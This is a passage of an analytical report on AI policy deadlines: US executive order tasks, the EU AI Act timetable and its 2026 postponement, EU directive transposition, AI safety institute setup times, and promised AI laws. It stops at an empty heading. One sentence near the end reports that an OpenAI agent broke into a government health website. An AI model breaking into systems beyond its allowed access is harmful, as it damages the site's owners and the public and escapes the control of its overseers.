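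An agency can start something quickly because it controls every step. An attorney general can create a task force with a memo, and the Justice Department created another in November 2026 to coordinate enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Telling states that their laws conflict with federal policy takes longer because it invites lawsuits, so lawyers have to check every claim. Axios called the March items tough assignments on a tight timeline for agencies trying to write novel policies that would survive in court. The 90 days may never have been realistic, since an agency that takes comments for 30 days has 60 left to write the draft, read the comments and finish the text.

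The eight tasks are too few to prove this, and the pattern emerged only after the outcomes were known. It is also hard to separate the type of task from the office that did it, because the White House wrote the three documents and agencies outside it had the legal questions. The 2019 order helps separate them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency within the Commerce Department, had 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards for AI, and it published the plan in August 2019, when it was due. OMB, which is part of the White House, also had 180 days for its memo on how agencies should regulate AI. That task required a draft and a round of public comments, and the final memo was about 16 months late. In these two cases, the type of task seems to have mattered more than the office's closeness to the president.

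Political priority does not explain punctuality well either. Axios described knocking down state AI laws as one of the administration's biggest AI priorities, and senators were pressing for the broadband guidance, but both ran late. Routine follow-up may matter more. The White House published progress reports on Biden's order at each milestone, whereas no one seems to have kept a public tally of the 2019 and 2020 tasks until Stanford researchers did. Agencies' lists of AI uses provide some further evidence. By November 2022, 17 of 22 large departments and agencies whose finances OMB oversees closely under a 1990 law (77%) had published a list or declared that they had nothing to report. Among all 78 parent agencies, only 17 (22%) had published a list. Large departments also have more staff, and small agencies may have no AI to report, so oversight is only part of the explanation.

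Statutory deadlines are easier to enforce than those in executive orders, but in the Stanford data agencies had completed none of the four statutory tasks and at least seven of the 22 in executive orders (32%). Four linked tasks are weak evidence, but the EPA and Dodd-Frank records also show agencies missing many statutory deadlines. A court can enforce a deadline only if someone sues, and few people have a strong enough interest in a federal job category to sue the personnel office.

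When a policy is signed may matter as much as its form. The Trustworthy AI Order and the AI in Government Act both date from the last weeks of Trump's first term, so nearly all the work fell to his successor's officials. By November 2022 agencies had verifiably finished two of the 15 dated tasks in those measures (13%), against five of 11 (45%) in the February 2019 order. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may take a policy less seriously if they doubt it will last. Agencies also had almost two more years to carry out the 2019 order, which could explain some of the gap. They did most of the early work on Biden's order promptly, but a new president then revoked it. For both reasons, a task due after the next inauguration, in January 2029, deserves a lower probability than the same task due before it.

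## How the EU AI Act's timetable has held

The EU put its AI deadlines in a regulation, so changing one takes another law, not just a president's signature. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and scheduled its duties to take effect over the next three years. The dates on which its rules start to apply have a very different record from the deadlines for the European Commission, national governments and standards bodies to deliver work.

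### Dates that took effect on their own

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and sets rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems. These are either AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and policing, or AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the last three dates in this table.

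| Duties | First date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, and AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 | Began on time | None |
| General-purpose models, supervisory bodies, penalties | 2 August 2025 | Began on time | None |
| Most remaining rules, including telling people when they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Began on time | None |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
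| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Five of these six dates had arrived by December 2026, and three of the five had held, an on-time rate of 60%. The EU has already moved the sixth, and including it lowers the rate to 50%. Both figures overstate how well the timetable held, because the high-risk rows contain far more work for companies than the others do. The delay to content marking, however, was narrow. Providers of systems launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and only older systems got the extra four months.

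The Digital Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the date set in the law four months earlier.

A duty can begin on time long before the institutions around it are running. The chapter setting up the Act's supervisory bodies applied from 2 August 2025. One of those bodies is an advisory forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, more than 15 months after the chapter began to apply.

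### Work that someone had to deliver

Most of what the Act requires of governments has no deadline of its own. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 responsibilities for member states. Eighteen concern setting up the system of supervision, and Zenner found a completion date for only three of these. For most of the others, he could give only the date on which the surrounding articles begin to apply. This leaves few dated tasks to score, and the table below lists the main ones.

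| Work | Owed by | First date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of bodies that protect fundamental rights | Member states | 2 November 2024 | Countries finished at different times | Varies |
| Standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025 | First one usable from 14 October 2026, the rest unfinished | 17 months for the first |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Commission's AI Office | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | 69 days |
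| National authorities to enforce the Act | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Most countries had not reported theirs in July 2026 | About a year or more for most |
| National rules on penalties | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | Commission | 2 August 2025 | Draft on 26 September 2025, no final text by late July 2026 | About a year or more |
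| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | 106 days for the draft |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Replaced by guidance due on 2 September 2027 | 19 months, if the new date holds |
| An AI sandbox in every country | Member states | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2027 | 12 months, if the new date holds |

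None of the nine deadlines is confirmed as met on time. If every country had its penalty rules ready by August 2025, one of the nine was met, so the on-time rate is between 0% and 11%. The upper bound is implausible because a country that had not yet chosen an enforcement authority is unlikely to have finished its rules on fines.

The gap between 60% for dates of application and roughly zero for work products is large, but the two rates are hard to compare, because a date of application holds unless a majority votes to move it, while a work product is on time only if somebody finishes it. The rate for work products is also strict for the four rows where all 27 member states had to act, since one late country counts as a miss. A single organisation was responsible for each of the other five rows, and all five were late.

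The events behind the two rates are also not independent. The Commission was responsible for four of the nine items, and the same officials and staff shortage may have affected several of them.

Most of the outcomes in the table come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, updated in summer 2026. It found that only a limited number of countries had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact. It listed Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, where national decisions were not yet final. If that list was complete, between five and eight of the 27 EU countries (19% to 30%) had done so almost a year after the deadline.

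A country can choose an authority without reporting it, so these figures are a little too low as a measure of readiness. Germany is not on the list, although Zenner wrote in August 2024 that it had already chosen its network regulator and its accreditation body. Still, a company often could not find out from the official list who would supervise it.

The code of practice, which tells companies how to meet the duties on general-purpose models, was the least late of the finished items. It took 343 days from the Act's entry into force, when the law allowed 274, an overrun ratio of 1.25. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems had a ratio of about 1.2, and the ratio for the final version will be higher. These overruns are modest compared with the White House memo on regulating AI, which had a ratio of 3.6, though the memo's ratio, unlike the guidelines', is for a final text.

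The Commission attributed the delay in the guidelines to their content rather than its workload. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's note, reports that the Commission official Renate Nikolay signalled a delay on 26 January 2026, a week before the deadline, and spoke of the need for legal certainty. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* gives a related explanation, that officials needed more time to work in substantial feedback from interested parties. Both explanations may be true, and both fit the American pattern, in which documents that settle someone's legal position ran later than announcements and new committees.

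The Commission's timing looks better when measured against the dates the rules began to apply. It had to publish guidelines on the banned practices and on the definition of an AI system, but the Act set no deadline for either. It published them on 4 and 6 February 2025, two and four days after the rules they explain began to apply. The code of practice missed its deadline but came out 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began. The guidelines on transparency, which also had no deadline in the Act, came out on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties they cover began.

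So officials seem to work towards the day when companies will need the document, whatever the document's own deadline. Similarly, the Waterloo students missed their own predicted dates but mostly met the ones their instructors set. The high-risk guidelines break the pattern, but their real deadline had weakened because the Commission had already proposed postponing the duties they were meant to explain by the time they were due. A handful of documents cannot prove this, and classifying high-risk systems may just be harder.

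### When the first standard arrived

Sources disagree by three months on the date of the first standard, because standards bodies adopt a European standard before it gains legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July, while the European Parliament's briefing dates publication to October. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted the text on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

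The October date is the one that matters to companies, because a harmonised standard gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal has cited it.

The Commission had allowed about 23 months for the standards. The first, on quality management (how a company organises and documents its development work), took about 41 months to become usable, an overrun ratio of 1.8. Others, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development in October 2026, so their ratios will be higher.

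### From late standards to a new law

The original plan left companies 15 months between the standards, due in April 2025, and the start of the high-risk duties in August 2026. They would have used that time to read the standards, change their systems and documentation, and in some cases book an outside assessor.

In June 2025, after the April date had passed, the Commission reset the deadline to August, which would have cut the gap to about 11 months. Two months was an unrealistic estimate of the remaining work on documents already overdue, and CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too.

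Also in August 2025, most member states failed to report their authorities. Each country needs a "notifying authority" to approve the independent assessors, called notified bodies, that check certain systems before sale.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties. It then missed its February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines. Six months before the duties were due to apply, companies could not be sure whether their systems were high-risk, had no standard to follow, and in many countries did not know their regulator.

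Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on the postponement before 2 August 2026, when the duties were due to begin. They expected a deal in late April, but a disagreement over which product laws the Act should cover delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one in May. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. EU laws usually take effect twenty days after publication, but this one did so after three, and its text gives the approaching deadline as the reason.

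The official reasons for the new dates match this sequence. The preamble cites late standards, late guidance and late national authorities, and concludes that these delays would raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. It also lists the "delayed availability" of common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. So part of the case for postponement was that the Commission had not done work it could have done.

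#### The adoption date

The European Parliament's briefing says that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Digital Omnibus on 29 May 2026. The text in the Official Journal gives a different sequence:

- 16 June: Parliament adopts its position
- 29 June: the Council adopts the law
- 8 July: signature, which gives the regulation its official date
- 24 July: publication
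- 27 July: entry into force

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms the dates of signature and publication. The briefing's date should probably be 29 June. The mistake is harmless to a company, but anyone using that date to measure how long the EU takes to postpone a law would get a result that is wrong by a month or two.

A second, more important discrepancy concerns the Commission's deadline for publishing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that it has moved to August 2027, but in the Official Journal text that date applies to different guidelines, on how the Act fits together with existing product law. The February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines is unchanged, so they are still overdue.

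### A repair or a reward?

Defenders of the postponement can point out that the EU moved only the duties whose supporting documents were late. It kept the dates for the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, which did not depend on the missing standards. Enforcing the postponed duties on time would have forced companies to interpret broad legal wording by themselves and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. Many countries would have had no regulator to answer questions or check compliance.

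Biometric systems are the worst case. Under the Act, a company that sells a facial recognition system can assess it in-house only if it follows harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. In August 2026, no standards would have been in legal force, and many countries would have had no authority able to approve notified bodies, so the company could have been left without a lawful way to sell its product.

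That example does not generalise well, though. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently needs an outside assessor. The makers of CV-screening or exam-marking software check their own systems. The missing standards raised their costs and legal risk, but standards are voluntary, and the companies could have complied without them.

Critics can also point to who gained and who lost from the delay. The organisations that missed their deadlines faced no penalty, and several got new deadlines. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while their slower competitors saved it. Job applicants and others assessed by the affected AI systems lost 16 months of protection.

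Some of that protection may never take effect. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore extends this exemption to systems first sold in between. Under the exemption, systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a date that the Digital Omnibus did not move.

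A third possibility is that late standards prompted the change but were not its only cause. The same law softened the duty to train staff in AI, gave medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had, and took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. Late standards don't explain any of these changes. The Future of Privacy Forum places the law within the Commission's wider push for simpler rules and more competitive companies. That agenda gave the Commission less reason to try to keep the old date, for example by writing common specifications.

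On balance, seeing the change as a repair better explains the choice of dates, while seeing it as a reward better describes the incentives it leaves behind. The next test is whether the remaining work is finished on time now that everyone has seen a deadline move. Uuk reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, which suggests that they do not regard the new dates as settled.

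The new timetable does not clearly leave more time to prepare than the old one. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale was originally due six months before the duties on listed uses began, and is now due three months before. The guidelines on product law, the sandboxes and a set of detailed exemptions are all due on 1 or 2 August 2027, four months before those duties begin. To restore the original 15-month gap between the standards and the duties, CEN and CENELEC would have needed to finish every standard by about the start of September 2026, and none had legal effect by then. The law calls for the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" but sets no date for most of them.

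Moving a deadline creates uncertainty even when the new date is better. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, called the high-risk deadline "clunky and uncertain" and said it gave no legal certainty to developers, their customers or regulators. Between November 2025 and July 2026, existing law set one date and the Commission's proposal pointed to a later one, so cautious companies had to prepare for the earlier date. Companies that counted on the postponement turned out to be right, and may count on another one next time.

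### How often EU countries meet deadlines

The AI Act is only one law, so its record should be compared with a wider reference class. The closest match for the delays in setting up national authorities is the transposition of directives. A directive sets a goal and a deadline by which each member state must write it into national law. If a country does not report that it has done so, the Commission can open proceedings, which may end in fines. It usually sends the first letters within weeks of the deadline, so the number of letters is a rough count of the countries that were late.

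NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and hospitals. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. In late November the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not fully doing so. Three earlier digital directives had similar results.

| Directive | Deadline | Countries that received a first letter | Share that had reported full transposition |
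|---|---|---|---|
| First network security directive (NIS) | May 2018 | 17 of 28 | 39% |
| Electronic communications code | December 2020 | 24 of 27 | 11% |
| Copyright in the digital single market | June 2021 | 23 of 27 | 15% |
| NIS2 | October 2024 | 23 of 27 | 15% |

Across the four directives, countries were on time in 22 of 109 cases, or 20%. The true rate is a little lower, because the letters went out six to ten weeks after each deadline and countries that were only a few weeks late did not receive one. These are also prominent directives, not a random sample. Less prominent technical ones may do better because they give national parliaments less to argue about.

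Countries that miss a deadline catch up slowly. In May 2025, almost seven months after the NIS2 deadline, the Commission sent a second warning to 19 of the 27 member states, so eight (30%) had finished passing the directive into national law. Between five and eight countries had reported their AI Act authorities after almost twelve months. Choosing an authority should be easier than passing a cybersecurity law, so the AI Act record is no better than the directives' and probably somewhat worse.

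The Commission's headline figure is very different. Its Single Market Scoreboard tracks the share of directives past their deadline that countries have not fully transposed, and the EU average has stayed near 1% for most of the past decade. The figure is accurate, but it covers roughly a thousand directives, nearly all of them many years old, so it shows that about 99% are eventually transposed. Predicting whether a country will transpose a new directive by its deadline requires the on-time rate, which was 20% for these four.

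### How often the EU postpones a regulation

A regulation, unlike a directive, binds everyone directly on its date of application. The EU keeps most of those dates. Among its best-known digital regulations, eight others have reached their main date of application since 2018, and all eight kept it:

- the General Data Protection Regulation (May 2018)
- the rules on online platforms' dealings with business users (July 2020)
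- the Digital Markets Act (May 2023)
- the Data Governance Act (September 2023)
- the Digital Services Act (February 2024)
- the rules on crypto-assets (December 2024)
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act, on banks' IT security (January 2025)
- the Data Act (September 2025)

If the AI Act counts as postponed, eight of the nine laws in the class (89%) have kept their dates. The class is small, and a different choice of laws would change the figure, but it suggests that postponement is less common than a list of famous cases implies.

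Postponed EU laws are easy to list. The EU delayed its MiFID II rules on financial markets by a year, to January 2018, and its medical devices regulation by a year, to May 2021. In 2023 it gave makers of older devices several more years. It has postponed its law against products linked to deforestation twice, from December 2024 to December 2026. These cases cannot show how often EU laws are postponed, because they were chosen for having been postponed. Parliament and the Council pass dozens of regulations a year, and almost nobody reports on the ones that begin on schedule.

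The postponed laws are more useful for understanding what causes delays. MiFID II needed data systems that regulators had not finished building. The EU extended the medical devices deadline in 2023 because there were too few notified bodies to certify all the devices, a kind of bottleneck it also feared for AI. The Commission justified the second deforestation delay by saying that the law's IT system could not handle the expected load. The EU made the first medical devices delay to spare health services during the pandemic, but in the other cases companies could not comply properly until somebody else had finished work they all depended on.

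Most of the eight laws that kept their dates depended less on third parties. In principle, a company could comply with the Digital Services Act by reading it and changing its own procedures. But laws are not always postponed when supporting documents are late. The Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, before the Commission had adopted its technical standard on subcontracting. That was one late document among many, whereas none of the AI Act's harmonised standards were in force a week before its high-risk duties were due to begin.

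The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, will be the next comparable case. It also relies on harmonised standards, and under the act as adopted its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's new date for listed uses. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first of these standards to 18 November 2026, almost 13 months before the main duties begin. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI Act standard only three weeks before the duties it supports were originally due to apply.

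## How long AI safety institutes take to start work

Since 2023, governments have set up at least ten public bodies to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. One of them, the European AI Office, was less than six months old when the AI Act entered into force, and it delivered its code of practice 69 days late. Ministers usually describe such a body as established on the day they announce it, but companies that want a model tested and regulators that want advice have to wait until later stages of its setup.

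| Body | Announced | Opened | First head | First test results or guidance of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Already in post | May 2024 |
| US | November 2023 | | 7 February 2024 | July 2024 (draft) |
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | 14 February 2024 | September 2024 |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | February 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
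| Canada | April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | | |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Already in post | |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | |
| India | 30 January 2025 | | | |
| France | January 2025 | January 2025 | | |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | June or July 2026 | May 2026 | 10 August 2026 |

A blank cell means the date is missing, not that nothing happened. "Opened" means the government launched the body or said it was operating. Singapore and France opened theirs on the day they announced them, because each gave existing organisations a new title.

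The American row has no opening date because the official record is ambiguous. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the notice naming Elizabeth Kelly as director, said both that the institute "will be established" and that it "was established". MeriTalk reported that NIST had announced the institute the previous November, so someone scoring the opening could defend either that month or the month of the notice.

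Each of the ten institutes began inside an existing organisation or as a new name for one, and none needed its own law before it could start.

| Body | Where it began | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Taskforce in the technology department | £100 million for the taskforce, April 2023 |
| US | NIST, a research agency | Up to $10 million, March 2024 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | |
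| EU AI Office | European Commission department | |
| Canada | Innovation department | C$50 million over five years, April 2024 |
| Singapore | University research centre | S$50 million for the centre, 2022 |
| South Korea | State research institute | |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Mission budget, March 2024 |
| France | Network of existing state bodies | |
| Australia | Industry department | A$29.8 million over four years, December 2025 |

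### Months to each stage

Some sources give the month but not the day, so the next table counts calendar months from the announcement. November to February, for example, is three months. A team or budget that existed before the announcement counts as zero months.

| Stage | Cases with a date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 6 | 0 months | 0 to 4 |
| Opening | 8 | 1.5 months | 0 to 8 |
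| First head | 7 | 3 months | 0 to 6 |
| First test results or guidance | 5 | 9 months | 7 to 13 |

The median time to open depends heavily on which opening date is used and which institutes are included. The EU AI Office counts as open from February 2024, when the Commission's decision creating it took effect, but it had no head until May and no internal structure until June. Counting from June raises the median for all eight institutes from 1.5 months to 3.5. Keeping the February date but leaving out Singapore and France, which only changed titles, raises it to four months.

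The time from announcement to first publication varies less than the time to opening. Britain opened its institute after a week and Australia took at least seven months, but Britain published its first work after seven months and Australia after nine. Britain's was a set of test results on several companies' models, but Australia's was a study it had paid an outside institute to write. The American institute issued draft guidance after eight months and published its first evaluation of a model after twelve, in November 2024.

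Five of the ten bodies have no date for this stage. If all five took longer than 13 months, the median for the whole group would be above 13 months instead of nine.

Joint tests by the institutes' international network do little to fill the gaps, because a country's participation is evidence that it has experts but not much evidence that its institute is working. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 10 February 2025) lists Canada, the EU, France and South Korea among the participants in a test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages. France's institute was ten days old on that date. Australia also took part, more than nine months before it announced an institute, by drawing on researchers at bodies such as its national science agency.

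### Australia's first nine months

Australia's case shows the stages most clearly, because the government had to release its internal planning. It is also the only one of the ten cases with a clear promised opening date. On 25 November 2025, the industry minister told reporters that he expected the institute to be "up and running early in 2026" (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

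The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) reproduces a briefing that officials had cleared for him the day before. The briefing said that some functions already existed, such as monitoring risks and working with other countries. Hiring staff and buying computer systems would take several months, and progress would be slower over the summer holidays. The department expected to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026.

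The funding came in December, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager. Applications closed on 1 February, according to its *General Manager, AI Safety Institute* (2025). An update for ministers that month promised "operational capability" from April, a vaguer goal than in-house testing.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who led work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, started as the institute's general manager in May. Australia's public broadcaster, ABC News (2026), called her its first confirmed member. The department would say only that the institute would be "operational soon", although Australia had just signed an agreement with Britain to share research and information on AI risks. Weeks later, Ayres told a Senate committee that the institute was still recruiting (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*).

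In July the assistant minister, Charlton, said in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute was already testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month of operations. That wording leaves open whether the in-house capability due in April existed. The institute's first publication, on 10 August, was a framework for managing risks when AI agents from different organisations interact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) credits the work to the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

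If the institute opened around 1 July and "early in 2026" ended with April, the overrun ratio is about 1.4. The department also missed its internal schedule, which roughly matched what the minister said in public. This suggests the delay came from optimism or slow hiring rather than from the minister naming a date that officials did not believe.

The ratio depends on a baseline of November 2025, but Australia had promised an institute 18 months earlier, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Charlton described the 2025 announcement as delivering on that commitment. The 2024 promise set no date, but the institute opened about 25 months after it and published its first work after about 27.

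### Why some were quick

Having an existing team made the most difference. Britain could open its institute in a week because it was the Frontier AI Taskforce in a more permanent form, as the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* reports that building the first team took four months. Infosecurity Magazine dates the taskforce to April 2023. Counting from then, the first published test results took 13 months rather than seven, so part of Britain's apparent speed comes from counting from a later date.

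Japan had no such taskforce, but it put its institute inside an agency that already had offices, staff and a budget. The prime minister announced the institute in December 2023 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). It launched two months later, and its director, Akiko Murakami, started on the same day (economy ministry (METI), *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

Having money in place helped less. Canada's April 2024 budget announced its institute and gave it C$50 million, but the launch still took seven months. Canada had more partners to line up. The Logic describes an institute housed in the innovation department, with a separate research organisation funding outside scientists and the National Research Council working on policy problems such as cybersecurity. India had funding too. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub that universities and companies would join to take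 up projects. In March 2026, 14 months after the announcement, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as working but its tools and frameworks as still in development.

Summits affected the dates of announcements and launches. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Singapore and South Korea announced theirs at the Seoul summit, and France and India announced theirs less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The institutes' network first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Canada launched its institute eight days before the meeting, on 12 November, and South Korea opened its own within a week of it.

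International meetings seem to have influenced when institutes published their work, as well as when they held ceremonies. Britain published its first test results on the eve of the Seoul summit. The first American evaluation, done jointly with Britain, came out the day before the network of institutes met. European Commission officials similarly published their AI Act guidance close to the day companies needed it. A forecaster can reasonably expect an institute to publish something just before the next international meeting, though it may not be finished.

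Governments do not control every step, however, because an institute with a director, staff and money may still be unable to test a model if its owner has not handed it over. Eight leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute check their products before release, but The Logic reports that the institute then had trouble getting access.

### Changes of name and mandate

An institute that opens and later changes its purpose still counts as delivered, but it may no longer do the work needed by people who planned to work with it. Its survival therefore needs a separate score, based mostly on whether it still exists, whether its mandate is the same, and whether it has kept its budget.

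Of the three institutes announced in 2023, two had new names by mid-2025.

- The British body had been the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce before it became the AI Safety Institute. Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* was already remarking on its "bevy of names" at that point. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. At its launch, the prime minister had included bias and misinformation among the risks it would study. Under the new name it concentrated on crime and national security, and the government said it would not focus on bias.
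- The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind it and Kelly had left. The Commerce Department gave the centre a narrower job, centred on voluntary agreements with companies and on security risks, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.
- The Japanese institute kept its name, and Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still lists Murakami as executive director in July 2026.

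The American institute continued testing after it was renamed, and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The policy site hey.paris describes the institute as "gutted", which is fairer as a description of its original purpose than of its testing. Britain's institute shows more continuity. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new role for the institute's chief technology officer, who had helped set it up under its earlier name.

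Both renamings followed a change of governing party, while the institutes in Japan and Canada outlasted changes of prime minister within the same party. Three or four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Burnham's cancellation of the digital identity scheme shows that a new leader from the same party can change policy just as sharply.

The network of institutes also changed its name. The Australian briefing of November 2025 calls it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, while the department's next update, cleared ten weeks later, calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A forecaster who wrote a question about "AI safety institutes" in 2024 would now have to decide whether half the leading examples qualify, which is a good reason to define such a body by its work instead of its title.

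Institutes' budgets differ more than their opening dates. Dudley-Nicholson puts the British institute's funding at $120 million a year, about 16 times the Australian average of $7.5 million. An early opening date therefore does not reliably predict how many models an institute will be able to test.

### What ten cases can support

A small class can give a rough middle value. Suppose the five institutes with a first publication were a random sample of all such institutes. The true median would lie outside their range only if all five fell on the same side of it. For *n* cases, the chance of avoiding this is

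1 − 2 × (1/2)^*n*

which is 94% when *n* is five. So 7 to 13 months would be a reasonable interval for the median time to a first publication.

The extremes are much less certain. If the next institute is like the earlier ones, the chance that it takes longer than all *n* of them is 1/(*n* + 1). That gives a one in nine chance of needing more than eight months to open, and a one in six chance of needing more than 13 months to publish. The data don't show how much longer it might take. They also can't support an 80% uplift, because only Australia had a clear promised date to overrun. A forecaster can instead apply the durations in this class directly to a newly announced institute.

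The ten institutes provide less information than ten independent cases would, because governments copied one another's designs and launched around the same meetings. The list also omits bodies that governments promised and then dropped. For example, Australia's institute replaced an AI advisory body that the government had announced in 2024, and the department had already spent A$188,337 selecting its members. Including that body would barely change the median opening time but would lower the eventual delivery rate.

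New public bodies in general would make a larger class, provided the forecaster separates those that need legislation from those that do not. The UK Infrastructure Bank, which the Treasury set up as a company before parliament gave it a statute, opened in June 2021, seven months after its announcement. That is within the range for AI institutes. Bodies that had to wait for a law took far longer:

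- Britain's research funding agency ARIA took 23 months, from February 2021 to January 2023, and the first person chosen to run it withdrew before starting.
- The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took 25 months from President Obama's proposal to its opening in July 2011, and got its first director six months after that.
- The European Public Prosecutor's Office took almost eight years from the Commission's proposal in 2013.

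These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they show only how far apart the two groups can be. To build a proper reference class, a forecaster would list every new body announced in one country over a fixed period, including the cancelled ones, and record the same stages for each.

Australia has since announced one body of each kind. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to immediately establish an Office of AI within his own department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI*). In November he announced an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce standards set in legislation, with fines that the government had yet to specify. The ten institutes are a fair guide to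 how quickly the office could start, but the regulator should be compared with the bodies that had to wait for a law.

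## Promised AI laws and international agreements

Officials who set a deadline for a law or treaty have less control over meeting it than an agency has over finishing a report. A promised law needs continued government support, time in the legislative calendar and a majority in one or two chambers. The ministers who announced Australia's AI regulator, for example, can draft its law, but only parliament can pass it. A treaty needs dozens of governments, and often all of them must agree.

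Many promised laws never pass. In many legislatures, unfinished bills lapse when the term ends, so a delayed bill may never become law. The US Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 laws out of roughly 16,000 bills, or about 2%. That rate is far too low an estimate for laws a government has promised, because most of those bills never had much support. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that many parties that entered government were very likely to keep their pledges, especially if they governed alone.

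Five well-known AI promises did worse than that study would suggest.

| Promise | First date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK law on the most powerful AI models | By November 2025 | No bill by December 2026 | Late, with no new date |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | 2025 at the earliest | Lapsed in January 2025 | Dropped |
| US federal law overriding state AI laws | 4 July 2025 | Senate removed it from the bill; new drafts since | Dropped, then revived as a draft |
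| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed, then repealed for a narrower law due on 1 January 2027 | Replaced |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Began that day, with fines suspended | On time, but weakened |

One of the five deadlines was met. Colorado and South Korea had already passed their laws at the start of the period measured, so their deadlines were for the laws to take effect. The other three were promises to pass new measures, and none has produced a law.

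### The three that did not pass

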